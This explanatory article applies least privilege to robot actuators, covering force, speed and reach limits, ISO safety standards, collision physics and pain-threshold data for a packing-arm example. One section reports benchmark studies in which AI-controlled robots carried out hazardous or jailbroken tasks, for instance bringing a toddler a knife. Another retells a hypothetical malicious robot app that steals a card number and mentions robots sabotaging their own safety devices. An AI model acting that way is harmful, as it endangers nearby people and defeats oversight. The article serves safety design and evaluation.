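# Least privilege for actuators: force limits, geofences and speed caps

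## Least privilege when the resource is physical motion

Least privilege for actuators means giving a moving machine only as much force, speed, energy and space as its job needs. An actuator is a part that turns a command into physical movement or force, such as a motor, gripper, rotor or brake. For example, a robot arm that packs boxes at a bench, beside a person folding the cartons, needs to reach from the conveyor to the carton, grip the goods firmly enough to hold them and lift the heaviest item. The arm should be unable, rather than just unlikely, to swing across the person's half of the bench, run at full speed while someone's hands are in the carton, start up while the person clears a jam, or pin a wrist against the table edge, because the job requires none of these motions.

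The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator. A multipurpose machine has more strength and reach than most of its jobs require, so someone has to limit both to what each job needs.

The principle of least privilege comes from computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included it among eight design principles for computers that many people share. It says that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage an accident or error can do. That argument needs no attacker, so it carries over easily to a machine whose everyday failure is a mistake. Their second reason was that when fewer programs hold a privilege, people have fewer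 programs to audit after someone misuses it.

Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is to start from no access and list what is allowed. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because users soon complain if the system refuses something they need, but normal work continues if it allows something it should have blocked. For the packing arm, the designer would list the region, speeds and forces that packing needs and block everything else. A list of dangerous motions would have omissions, and nobody would notice them until the arm made one of the missing motions.

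The arm's policy is the program that chooses its next action from what it senses, and a learned policy is one trained on data. A physical limit is an enforced bound on position, speed, force, pressure or energy. Neither an instruction telling the policy to be gentle nor a long record of gentle behavior is a physical limit.

### What changes when the permission is to move

Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest example of protection is a piece of hardware between a processor and its memory. It holds two numbers, the start and length of a program's share of memory, and checks every address the program uses against them. The check is exact and happens before the program accesses memory, but neither is true of checks on physical motion.

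The first problem is that inertia keeps an arm moving after its permission to move is revoked. Suppose the arm's gripper is moving at 1 m/s, the control system takes 0.1 s to react, and the brakes then slow the arm at 5 m/s². The gripper covers 0.1 m before braking starts and v²/2a, another 0.1 m, before it stops. At half the speed, the total drops from 20 cm to 7.5 cm. Permission to move at 1 m/s therefore includes permission to travel 20 cm after revocation, and a designer who wants a shorter distance has to lower the speed or improve the brakes. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized a milder form of this problem with files, where the owner at least has a choice. An owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it can either let the user finish with sensitive data or cut the user off in the middle of a task.

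Withdrawing a machine's permission to move also requires a safe state, which is a condition the machine can always reach and remain in without causing harm. For the packing arm this is usually standstill, but cutting the power is unsafe if the arm then sags onto a hand or drops its carton. For a drone in flight, stopping the rotors is about the worst option. A computer can deny a request and leave everything as it was, but the designer of a moving machine has to decide what the machine will physically do when a request is denied. *Machine Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), lists a related requirement of European machinery rules that loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation.

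Hardware has the exact value of a memory address, but a robot's controller has to estimate the position of a gripper from the joint angles and from figures that a person entered, such as the length of the tool. If the gripper is 10 cm longer than the figure entered, its fingertips can be 10 cm over a boundary before the software registers a crossing. The part of ISO's robot standard that deals with the robot alone has one clause on the tool setting and another on the payload setting (ISO, 2025). A person's position is usually harder to establish than the arm's, because people have no joint sensors and a scanner or camera has to find them. A boundary therefore needs a margin for measurement error as well as the margin for stopping.

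Permission to write to a file covers the same act whoever is in the room, but the harm a permitted push can do depends on which part of the body it hits and what the robot is holding, even when the force is measured perfectly. A push that does no harm to a thigh can injure a face, which is why contact thresholds differ by body region. If the person at the packing bench sits down, their face may be where their hip was. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is a small but harmful load, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. A force limit in newtons therefore rests on assumptions about posture, tool and product, and is only as reliable as those assumptions.

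Finally, nobody can undo an injury, whereas an administrator can restore a deleted file from a copy. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss accepting a reliable record of a breach instead of full prevention, since an army that knows its plan has leaked may be able to draw up another. A record is a poor substitute for prevention when someone could lose a finger. Nobody can recall a leaked medical file either, but the difference from computing is sharp enough that machine safety bases its grading on reversibility. The usual risk graph, as Lundteigen presents it, starts with whether the injury would normally be reversible, followed by how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.

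### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, and it is built and rated to a stated reliability. On the packing arm, a function that caps speed consists of the sensors that measure the joints' motion, the logic that compares the measurement with the cap, and the devices that stop the motors. The rating covers all these parts together, so a function with good logic but a poor switch has a poor rating.

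The rating is a performance level, or PL, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). It comes from ISO 13849, the general standard for safety-related control systems, and each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below are from Lundteigen. The last column converts them to years for a function that runs continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years per dangerous failure |
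|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

PL d, the level that comes up most often with robots, means that the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Across a thousand arms running day and night, that is about one to nine failures a year. A dangerous failure leads to injury only if, before anyone repairs the fault, the arm does something the function would have prevented while a person is where it can hurt them.

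Lundteigen uses a circular saw to show how a designer determines the required level. A sensor on the saw's door cuts the drive when the operator opens it. The blade could kill or cause heavy bleeding, so the injury counts as irreversible. The operator has to open the door from time to time to clear metal shavings. The risk is lower because the blade is in plain view and there is room to step back. Given these factors, the graph requires PL d for the door function.

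The performance level (PL) does not indicate whether the limit itself is right. A 3 m/s speed cap built to PL e will very reliably hold a machine to 3 m/s, even if that is too fast to be safe.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

ISO 10218 is the governing standard for industrial arms. Its 2011 edition covered the robot in Part 1 and its installation in Part 2. In 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, on people and robots working together. Nelson Shea (2025), who led its introduction as chair of the responsible committee, describes it in *Warning! Explicit Content* as an extension of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition and took in most of the specification's requirements. The limits on contact between robot and person are now in an annex to Part 2. ISO also stopped using the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that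 only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. An application is the robot together with its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery.

The change of wording has practical consequences. In Packaging News' *What's in a name?*, Rosanne Jessop, who manages the safety-automation firm Pilz in Australia and New Zealand, points out that a robot is the same whether a company puts it inside a fence or in the open among people. Only the job and its surroundings differ. Saltzer and Schroeder also tied privileges to the job, and the packing arm shows why. If the product changes from paper tissues to kitchen knives, the arm's limits need to be reassessed even though the arm itself is unchanged.

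The 2025 edition also tailors reliability requirements to the case, giving each safety function its own default level. Under the earlier edition, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, all safety functions had to meet PL d with a prescribed fault-tolerant hardware structure. Now reduced speed (no more than 250 mm/s) and the protective stop triggered by a light curtain or scanner default to PL d, while the emergency stop defaults to PL c. A designer may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required functions in the 2025 edition, up from just a few in 2011.

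### Why a limit outside the policy holds when the policy is wrong

Suppose the packing arm's learned policy mistakes a hand for a carton flap and commands a push at 1 m/s. A safety function set to 250 mm/s compares the arm's measured speed with that limit and stops the arm if it is moving too fast, without using the camera image or the policy's classification. The arm may briefly overshoot while it brakes, but it stops whether the cause was a misread image, a programming bug or an intruder on the network. The safety function works without anyone having predicted the error, which is most of its attraction with a learned policy, because no engineer can list in advance every mistake such a policy might make. The memory hardware of 1975 had the same advantage, since a faulty program could calculate any address and still reach only its own share of memory.

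The most basic requirement for this protection is that the policy cannot change the limit. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that if any running program could load new numbers into the memory check, there would be no protection, so in their design only a supervisor program can load them. The equivalent on a robot is a safety controller that the policy cannot write to and whose settings only an authorized person can change.

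The policy must also be unable to delay the check. A program that takes up too much processor time can delay a stop until it is useless, without changing the limit. ISO 13849 therefore requires designers to show that ordinary functions cannot block or delay safety functions, either in normal operation or during a fault. Lundteigen mentions separate processors and certified safety cores as ways to prevent such interference.

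Every command also has to pass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation, and they extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. With a robot, those are the times when a person is most likely to have an arm inside the machine.

It is harder to give a limit information that stays correct when the policy's information is wrong. A speed cap is the easy case because it uses joint readings, not the camera. A rule that slows the arm when a person comes near has to detect the person. If it relies on the policy's own vision system, a single failure to detect a hand makes both the policy and the limit fail, even if they are wired separately.

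Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, because flaws in them do not show up in normal use. A check that compares a speed with a cap is easily small enough. Safety filters, which replace an unsafe command with a safe one so work can continue, are more useful to the factory but harder to inspect.

The surest way to limit a robot's force is to give it motors too weak to hurt anyone, so that no check is needed. European machinery rules, as IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes them, rank this kind of inherently safe design above protective measures, and protective measures above information for users. The 2025 standard recognizes such machines as Class I robots, and Freda and Pera (2025) stress that the class depends on the arm's maximum capability, with no credit for safety functions.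 IBF Solutions notes that PL b is usually enough for these robots because so little depends on their controls. Few arms qualify, though. An arm that can lift a full carton can generally hurt the person next to it, so its limit has to come from a safety function.

These limits don't make the policy correct. An arm that stays within them can still crush the goods, pack the wrong item, or drop a tin on someone's foot. How much harm remains possible depends on how closely the limits fit the task, and limits loose enough for every product the line might pack will allow a good deal of harm.

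## Turning a task into physical limits

To fit limits closely to a task, a designer first has to write down the motions the job needs and the people and things the machine could reach. For each way the machine could do harm, the designer then chooses a quantity to limit, decides whether the limit stays fixed or varies with the situation, and decides which part of the machine will enforce it. A designer who starts from the robot's settings menu instead will limit what the menu offers and may miss hazards it doesn't cover.

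### Motions, reach and quantities

The packing arm needs only a few motions. It reaches over the end of the conveyor, grips an item, lifts it, carries it 80 cm to the carton, lowers it and returns. The heaviest item weighs 2 kg. (All numbers for this arm are illustrative.) The list of motions should also include rare ones, such as backing out after a jam. If the limits forbid these, someone will have to switch the limits off when the arm needs them.

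Two people come within the arm's reach. The carton folder's hands are beside the carton all day, and their head comes close when they lean or sit. The mechanic reaches into the machine with both arms to clear jams. The arm could pin a hand against the bench edge or the carton wall. It can also reach the conveyor's buttons, the tape cutter's blade and its own cables.

The designer then matches each danger to a quantity. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot* lists the limit functions on a present-day arm:

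- Tool position: keeps the tool and the elbow, which the software models as spheres, inside one space or out of another.
- Tool orientation: keeps the tool from tilting past a set angle.
- Tool speed: keeps the arm slow enough for a person to escape. The maximum is 250 mm/s in manual mode and when someone teaches the arm by guiding it.
- Force, power and collision detection: limit force and pressure in a collision.
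- Momentum: limits the energy and impact load of a collision.

These functions protect against different injuries. The harm from a blow depends mostly on the arm's speed and moving mass, whereas the harm to a pinned hand depends on force, however slowly the arm moves. A power limit protects poorly against pinning injuries because power is force times speed, so it allows more force as the arm slows. A cap of 80 W allows 80 N at 1 m/s but 320 N at 0.25 m/s.

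A speed cap also has to specify what the speed is measured relative to. If the arm rides on a carriage moving at 0.5 m/s, a cap of 0.25 m/s relative to the carriage lets the gripper pass a bystander at up to 0.75 m/s. Nelson Shea notes that manufacturers now have to explain how to apply the robot's speed limit when its base is moving.

The task sets the minimum force the gripper needs. Suppose the gripper squeezes a 2 kg item from two sides and lifts it with an acceleration of 3 m/s². Friction has to supply 2 × (9.8 + 3), or about 26 N. If the coefficient of friction is 0.4, each finger must press with 26/(2 × 0.4), or about 32 N. A grip limit of 40 N leaves a margin of about 25%. A gripper that can squeeze with 200 N can apply five times the force this limit allows.

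### Fixed and varying bounds

A fixed bound is simpler and needs less information, so the designer should try it first. For the packing arm, a fixed speed cap may be too slow. Each item takes 1.6 m of travel, out and back, plus perhaps 1.5 s to grip and release. Ignoring acceleration, a cycle takes 7.9 s at 250 mm/s and 3.1 s at 1 m/s. With a permanent cap of 250 mm/s, the arm can keep up if an item arrives every 10 s, but not if one arrives every 4 s.

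The faster line therefore needs a speed cap of 1 m/s when nobody is near and 250 mm/s when somebody reaches in. The safety function then depends on detecting people, so its rating has to cover the detector too.

### Where to enforce each limit

The most rigid place to set a limit is the mechanism itself. A steel stop beside the base joint blocks the arm's swing regardless of what a program commands, and a weak motor cannot push harder than its design allows. The stop fails if someone unbolts it or fits it in the wrong position. Less obviously, a heavy arm with a weak motor can still hit hard if it falls or if the motor has had time to bring it up to speed. Both measures also greatly reduce flexibility. Someone has to halt production and use a wrench to move a stop, and a motor that is too weak to hurt anyone can't do most lifting jobs.

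ISO's Class I is for arms this weak. According to IBF Solutions, Class II covers all other industrial robots, which should be the vast majority, and their controls have to meet the usual higher requirements. An annex to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) sets out a test of the maximum force per manipulator to support a claim to Class I. That part of the standard treats the robot as partly completed machinery, so the class describes the arm and not the finished application, and a Class I arm holding a scalpel can still cut someone.

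A designer can also make just one part of a machine weak. The packing arm would probably be in Class II, but its gripper can have a motor that stalls at 40 N.

A safety-rated controller can hold different speed and force limits for different zones. An authorized person can change them without tools, but the new settings need checking before work resumes. If someone enters the wrong tool length or loosens a setting to keep the line moving, the controller will enforce the wrong limit. Hyundai Robotics tells users to check the zero points of the joint and torque sensors, the tool data and the password before they rely on the safety functions. The controller also works with numbers alone, so it cannot distinguish a carton flap from a hand.

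Ordinary software can use any data the factory has, such as a barcode, a weight or a camera image, and can change a limit from one item to the next. A bug, a crash, a slow process or an intruder can stop it from enforcing a limit, and nobody has rated how often that happens. It suits limits that would only spoil goods if breached. It also suits limits slightly tighter than the safety controller's, so that the arm normally slows down before the safety function has to stop it.

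The policy's training is the most flexible of the four places to put a limit, and the only one that can cover a rule like "don't hand a child a hot drink" without someone first reducing it to numbers or lists. It is also the easiest to defeat, because an unfamiliar scene, a misleading instruction or an unusual starting point may be enough. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes this problem in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large learned policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Several policies that no longer completed a prohibited task from the beginning still finished it when they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but did something else unsafe, such as dropping a bottle the robot was holding. The paper proposes training the robot to stop and keep hold of the object. That addresses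 the dropped bottle, but this fallback is also learned, so it may be defeated in the same ways.

Developers of robot models add other safeguards to training. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety layers ranging from reasoning about whether an action is sensible to low-level collision avoidance. According to OODA Loop, Google's earlier AutoRT system used prompts to steer its language model away from tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects and electrical appliances. Its robots also stopped automatically when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and human operators had a physical kill switch. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its newer models stop work when they detect a person, but that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

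A sensible rule is to enforce each limit with the mechanism that is hardest to change but still allows the job's normal variation. The packing arm never needs to swing behind its base, so a steel stop can prevent that. Its speed has to change during the shift, so the speed limit belongs in the safety controller. The list of permitted goods changes every week and depends on what an item is, so ordinary software has to enforce it.

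### A table of limits for the packing arm

The designer might write the following table for the version of the job with an item every 4 s. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Quantity | What the job needs | Limit | Fixed or varying | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | From the conveyor's end to the carton | Gripper and elbow turn back 23 cm short of the bench's midline | Fixed | Safety controller, with a steel stop on the base joint |
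| Gripper tilt | Fingers pointing down | 20° from vertical | Fixed | Safety controller |
| Speed | A cycle under 4 s | 1 m/s; 250 mm/s when someone reaches through a light curtain at the midline | Varying | Safety controller |
| Contact force | A few newtons, to settle goods in the carton | 60 N | Fixed | Safety controller |
| Grip force | 32 N | 40 N | Fixed | Gripper motor |
| Load | 2 kg | 2.5 kg | Fixed | Ordinary software, which skips heavier items |
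| Restart after a jam | No motion during clearing | Standstill until someone outside the machine presses reset | Varying | Safety controller |
| Goods | Boxed groceries | No blades, glass or hot items | Varies with the product list | Ordinary software reading barcodes |

The 23 cm in the reach limit is the arm's 20 cm stopping distance at 1 m/s plus 3 cm for errors in its measured position. The contact force limit has to be calculated separately, using thresholds for the parts of the body within reach.

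The column on what the job needs helps people see which limits to update when the job changes. If the heaviest item drops to 1 kg, anyone can see that the grip limit should drop too, which a list of settings alone would not show. According to Nelson Shea, the cell's supplier must also give users an instruction handbook covering the intended use and the limits of the range of motion, and the table can provide material for it.

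### Permissions for objects, places and people

Only the row on goods concerns what an object is. In *Building Secure Robot Applications* (2011), Finnicum and King proposed writing a robot's permissions mainly in terms of what objects are. They expected general-purpose robots to run downloaded apps, as phones do, and argued that phone-style permissions would fail.

Their best example is an app that makes a robot act like a Labrador and fetch a ball. The owner lets it use the camera, move the robot, use the arm and use the speakers (for barking), but withholds internet access. The app is malicious, and it watches through the camera until it sees the owner's credit card, then memorizes the number. When the owner is out, the robot picks up the telephone, dials and reads the number aloud. Each act is within a permission the owner granted, and no limit on speed or force would have prevented any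 of them.

Finnicum and King would instead permit the app to locate only tennis balls, identify and locate the user under a pseudonym, move to the ball or the user, and speak only when the user is present. The robot then has no permission to approach the telephone or to talk in an empty house.

The pseudonym comes from an app they built to fetch coffee with their robot, Isaac. The app receives a label for a person. It can query whether the person in front of the robot is the same one as before and where that person is likely to be, then send the robot there, all without access to the person's name or location.

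A third app checks whether a professor is in the office, and its permission depends on who is asking. Finnicum and King thought a fixed list of allowed people would always leave somebody out, such as a child's schoolteacher with a good reason to visit. They suggested a network of relationships with degrees of trust, which users correct when a decision seems too strict or too loose. Before telling a student that the professor is in, the robot would have to get approval from software acting for the professor. The student and the professor could both see the exchange later in a log.

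To enforce all this, they proposed a security kernel that carries every message between layers of software. The layers above it are, from lowest to highest, hardware drivers, navigation and vision, services that identify users and tennis balls, and apps. The kernel is small enough to inspect, and an app cannot bypass it to reach the motors.

The weak point is the service that identifies the ball or the user. Finnicum and King say that a robot can never determine with certainty who it is dealing with or where it is, and that developers had barely tested such systems against impostors. They call it a challenge to find permissions that are meaningful for security and that the robot can enforce. As a rough example of the gap, if an app checks 200 times a day whether its user is present, and the recognizer wrongly reports that the user is there 1% of the time, the robot grants two false permissions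 a day, whereas a safety function at PL d averages at least 114 years between dangerous failures.

They were willing to accept small mistakes about privacy, since people make them too. The same tolerance doesn't apply to a robot that mistakes a knife for a spoon. They also disagreed with O'Kane's earlier proposal to deliberately degrade a robot's sensors so that it cannot learn too much. They wanted the best affordable hardware, with privacy enforced in software, which is more flexible. For a household robot with many apps, that flexibility may be worth the risk. The packing arm has only one job, so it would lose little if its camera could see only the conveyor and the carton.

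Their paper also warns that a robot with an arm can reach parts of itself. It could turn its own camera, reconnect a sensor that someone unplugged on purpose, or sabotage its safety devices. The packing arm's reach limit should therefore exclude its own controller cabinet and the steel stop's bolts.

### Harm within the limits

An arm can stay within every limit in the table and still hurt someone. Pressing the conveyor's start button takes a few newtons, far below the 60 N limit, but the mechanic might have both arms between the rollers. The force limit bounds the energy the arm supplies, but the conveyor supplies the energy that does the damage. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives the household example of asking an AI-driven arm to put a screwdriver in a toaster. Lowering the force limit would not help in either case. The designer has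 to put the conveyor's button out of the arm's reach or wire the conveyor so it cannot start while its guard is open.

Some tools can't do their job without being able to injure people. Suppose the packing arm also slits open incoming boxes. A force of 10 N produces a pressure of 0.1 MPa through a pad of 1 cm², but 100 MPa through 0.1 mm² of blade edge. A pressure limit low enough to protect skin would leave the knife unable to cut cardboard, so the designer has to control where the blade can go, which way it points, whether a sheath covers it between cuts, and how close a person can come before the arm stops.

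Several weak robots can also do together what their limits prevent each from doing alone. Five arms that each stay below 60 N can together push with up to 300 N in the same direction. Two arms can trap a person if one blocks the way out while the other presses. Each arm's safety controller normally measures only that arm's joints, so none of the controllers detects a violation. Developers are now building this kind of cooperation deliberately. Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that different types of robots can communicate and work together on jobs that one could not do alone. A designer could divide the force limit among all the arms that can reach the same person, but five arms would then have 12 N each, which is too little for most work. Letting only one arm at a time into the shared space would preserve more of each arm's strength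 but take more time.

### Whether models recognize the danger

Nobody can list every hazardous button, blade and toaster in advance, so in homes and other varied places, safety depends heavily on whether the model controlling the robot detects the hazard. Google DeepMind tests this with the ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (March 2025) introduced the first of them.

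The second version has the most detailed results. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used AI models to turn injury reports from US hospital emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. Human raters supplied the correct answers. Another 164 images each came with a rule about the robot's body or task, such as a payload limit of 10 kg per arm.

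GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the likely injury from a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the top models scored 74%. Accuracy was lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury was off by 0.75 s on average, long enough for an arm moving at 1 m/s to travel 75 cm.

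In the test closest to least privilege, models had to point to the objects that a robot could handle under its rule, and pointing to any forbidden object counted as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors. Training can reduce violations. After Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics model on 200 more examples, with step-by-step reasoning about each object, it had a lower violation rate than every major model they tested.

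Those models date from 2025, and Google DeepMind has since moved on to testing models that supervise a robot. Its ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, puts a reasoning model in charge of a VLA. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervisor has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keep the VLA from attempting tasks it probably cannot do, and ask for human help when an instruction is ambiguous. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that their new reasoning model beat its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It halted a humanoid when someone was close and resumed only after the area was clear.

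The newest ASIMOV benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on November 10, 2026 and tests resistance to unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports jailbreak resistance of 99.5% for the company's Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, though Google DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark. Resisting a disguised request is a narrower skill than noticing a hazard that nobody has mentioned. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, adds that ASIMOV-Agentic does not settle what a specific robot is permitted to do at a specific site.

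Other tests have found that models are much better at recognizing a danger than at acting on it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the results don't measure how often models would fail in everyday use.

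The RoboHarm benchmark used real two-armed robots to test whether three AI policies would carry out five plainly hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

LBJ-Bench, the benchmark in *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), measures the gap with 91 hazardous household scenes. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the door's path. When asked, ten of twelve general-purpose models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. Harm was most common when only the image showed the hazard, and in about half of the harmful runs the model never mentioned the victim or the danger. The eight VLAs tested almost never refused. They did little harm because they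 could rarely complete the tasks, and further training on the tasks made them more harmful.

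## Setting force limits for contact with people

A model will sometimes miss a hand in plain view, so the designer has to assume that the packing arm will one day hit somebody, and make sure the blow is mild. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows robot and person to touch but keeps contact force, pressure or energy below set thresholds. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that PFL is the only one of the four ways of sharing a space in ISO/TS 15066 that accounts for physical contact.

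ISO sets separate limits for two phases of contact. Transient contact is the first half second of an impact. Quasi-static contact is the sustained pressing that may follow, such as when the arm pins a hand against the bench. People tolerate a brief load better than a lasting one, so for most of the body the transient limit is double the quasi-static limit. For the hand, the limits are 280 N and 140 N, the latter roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase.

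Before the arm touches anyone, the controller has no contact force to compare with the threshold, but it can cap the arm's speed. The designer therefore needs to know the speed at which an impact would just reach the threshold.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO's collision model treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that a robot or body part presents at the point and in the direction of contact, which can differ a lot from its actual mass. In an example from Zanella and colleagues, a forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg but counts as 75 kg, the whole body, because a standing person's leg can't get out of the way.

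The derivation has five steps:

1. The robot arrives with kinetic energy ½m_R v².
2. The flesh compresses, which slows the robot and speeds up the body part until both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is v* = m_R v/(m_R + m_H).
3. At that moment the flesh is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak. The two masses together still have kinetic energy ½(m_R + m_H)v*². The rest of the original energy has gone into the flesh, and it comes to E = ½μv², where μ = (1/m_R + 1/m_H)⁻¹ is called the reduced mass.
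4. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy E = F²/2k.
5. Setting the two energies equal gives ½μv² = F²/2k, so the highest permissible speed is v = F/√(μk).

ISO gets the same result by assuming that the robot and person don't bounce apart, though in real collisions they often do. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce. The model leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing during the contact, so the robot needs a force limit as well as a speed limit.

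A designer can equally well cap the energy E. SARA shield, a filter that corrects a learned policy's commands, uses the same contact thresholds.

The table below gives ISO/TS 15066's values for some body regions. The last column gives the formula's result for a robot with an effective mass of 15.5 kg hitting a body part that is free to recoil.

| Body region | Sustained limit (N) | Impact limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed (m/s) |
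|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | none given | 75 | 4.4 | – |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.27 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.53 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.66 |
| Upper arm | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1.09 |
| Forearm | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Hand | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.55 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 |

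The speed limit is lowest for contact with the lower leg, because it is stiff, sensitive and unable to recoil when the person is standing, and highest for the hand, because it is light enough for the robot to knock aside.

### A free hand and a pinned hand

Suppose the packing arm's moving parts, including the gripper, weigh 27 kg, and the arm is carrying its heaviest item, which weighs 2 kg. ISO/TS 15066 lets the designer estimate a robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the payload, which gives 13.5 + 2 = 15.5 kg.

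If the carton folder's hand is free, the reduced mass is (1/15.5 + 1/0.6)⁻¹ = 0.578 kg. With F = 280 N and k = 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m), the permissible speed is 280/√(0.578 × 75,000), about 1.35 m/s.

If the hand is against the bench, it can't recoil, so it behaves like a body of infinite mass. That makes 1/m_H zero and the reduced mass the robot's full 15.5 kg. The permissible speed drops to 280/√(15.5 × 75,000), about 0.26 m/s. At the 280 N limit, the flesh compresses by 3.7 mm and stores 0.52 J in both cases.

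Published figures for real arms agree. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives maximum speeds for contact with a pinned hand of 0.26 m/s for the UR10e, which has about 30 kg of moving parts, and 0.32 m/s for the KUKA LBR iiwa, which has about 20 kg. Neither arm carries a payload, so the effective masses are 15 kg and 10 kg. Using the sustained limit of 140 N instead halves the speeds to 0.13 and 0.16 m/s. This is a cautious way to treat sustained contact, because half a second after the impact the force depends mostly on the motors and brakes.

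Whether the hand is free or could be pinned is the most important judgment in the calculation, because the two cases differ fivefold. ISO/TS 15066 has no separate formula for the pinned case. It sets different force limits for impact and sustained pressing but uses the same masses for both. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body part's mass as infinite wherever something could trap it. At 1.35 m/s the arm carries 14 J and a free hand absorbs only 0.52 J, so the arm keeps most of its energy and sets the hand moving. If the hand is at a packing bench with a carton wall a few centimeters behind it, the arm soon pins it against the wall.

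The designer capped the packing arm at 250 mm/s when someone reaches in. At that speed, the formula predicts a peak force of 270 N on a pinned hand, just under the limit. At the arm's full speed of 1,000 mm/s, it predicts 1,080 N, nearly four times the limit. The arm therefore has to slow to the cap before the hand can reach it, which requires a separation distance.

The arm's force limit of 60 N is below every sustained limit in the table, including the 65 N for the face. But an impact at 250 mm/s would briefly put about 127 N on the face, and ISO gives no impact limit for the face that would permit this. The speed cap therefore can't protect the head of the person folding, which comes close to the arm when they lean or sit, so the arm's reach limit has to protect it.

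### What the pain studies measured

ISO sets its limits for unintended contact at the onset of pain, which leaves a margin before injury. The speeds in the table are only as reliable as the pain measurements they are based on, which vary a lot in quality.

The largest source is a project at the University of Mainz, which measured pain thresholds in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. A machine slowly pressed a small metal block into the skin until the person stopped it at the first slight pain. The project focused on peak pressure, and ISO's pressure limits come from this work. For example, the sustained limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 190 N/cm².

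The force limits in the table have a weaker basis. ISO took them from a survey of earlier literature, and for that reason *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls them preliminary. The 280 N in the worked example is one of these estimates, doubled to allow for the short duration of an impact, and does not come from impact tests on a large sample of hands.

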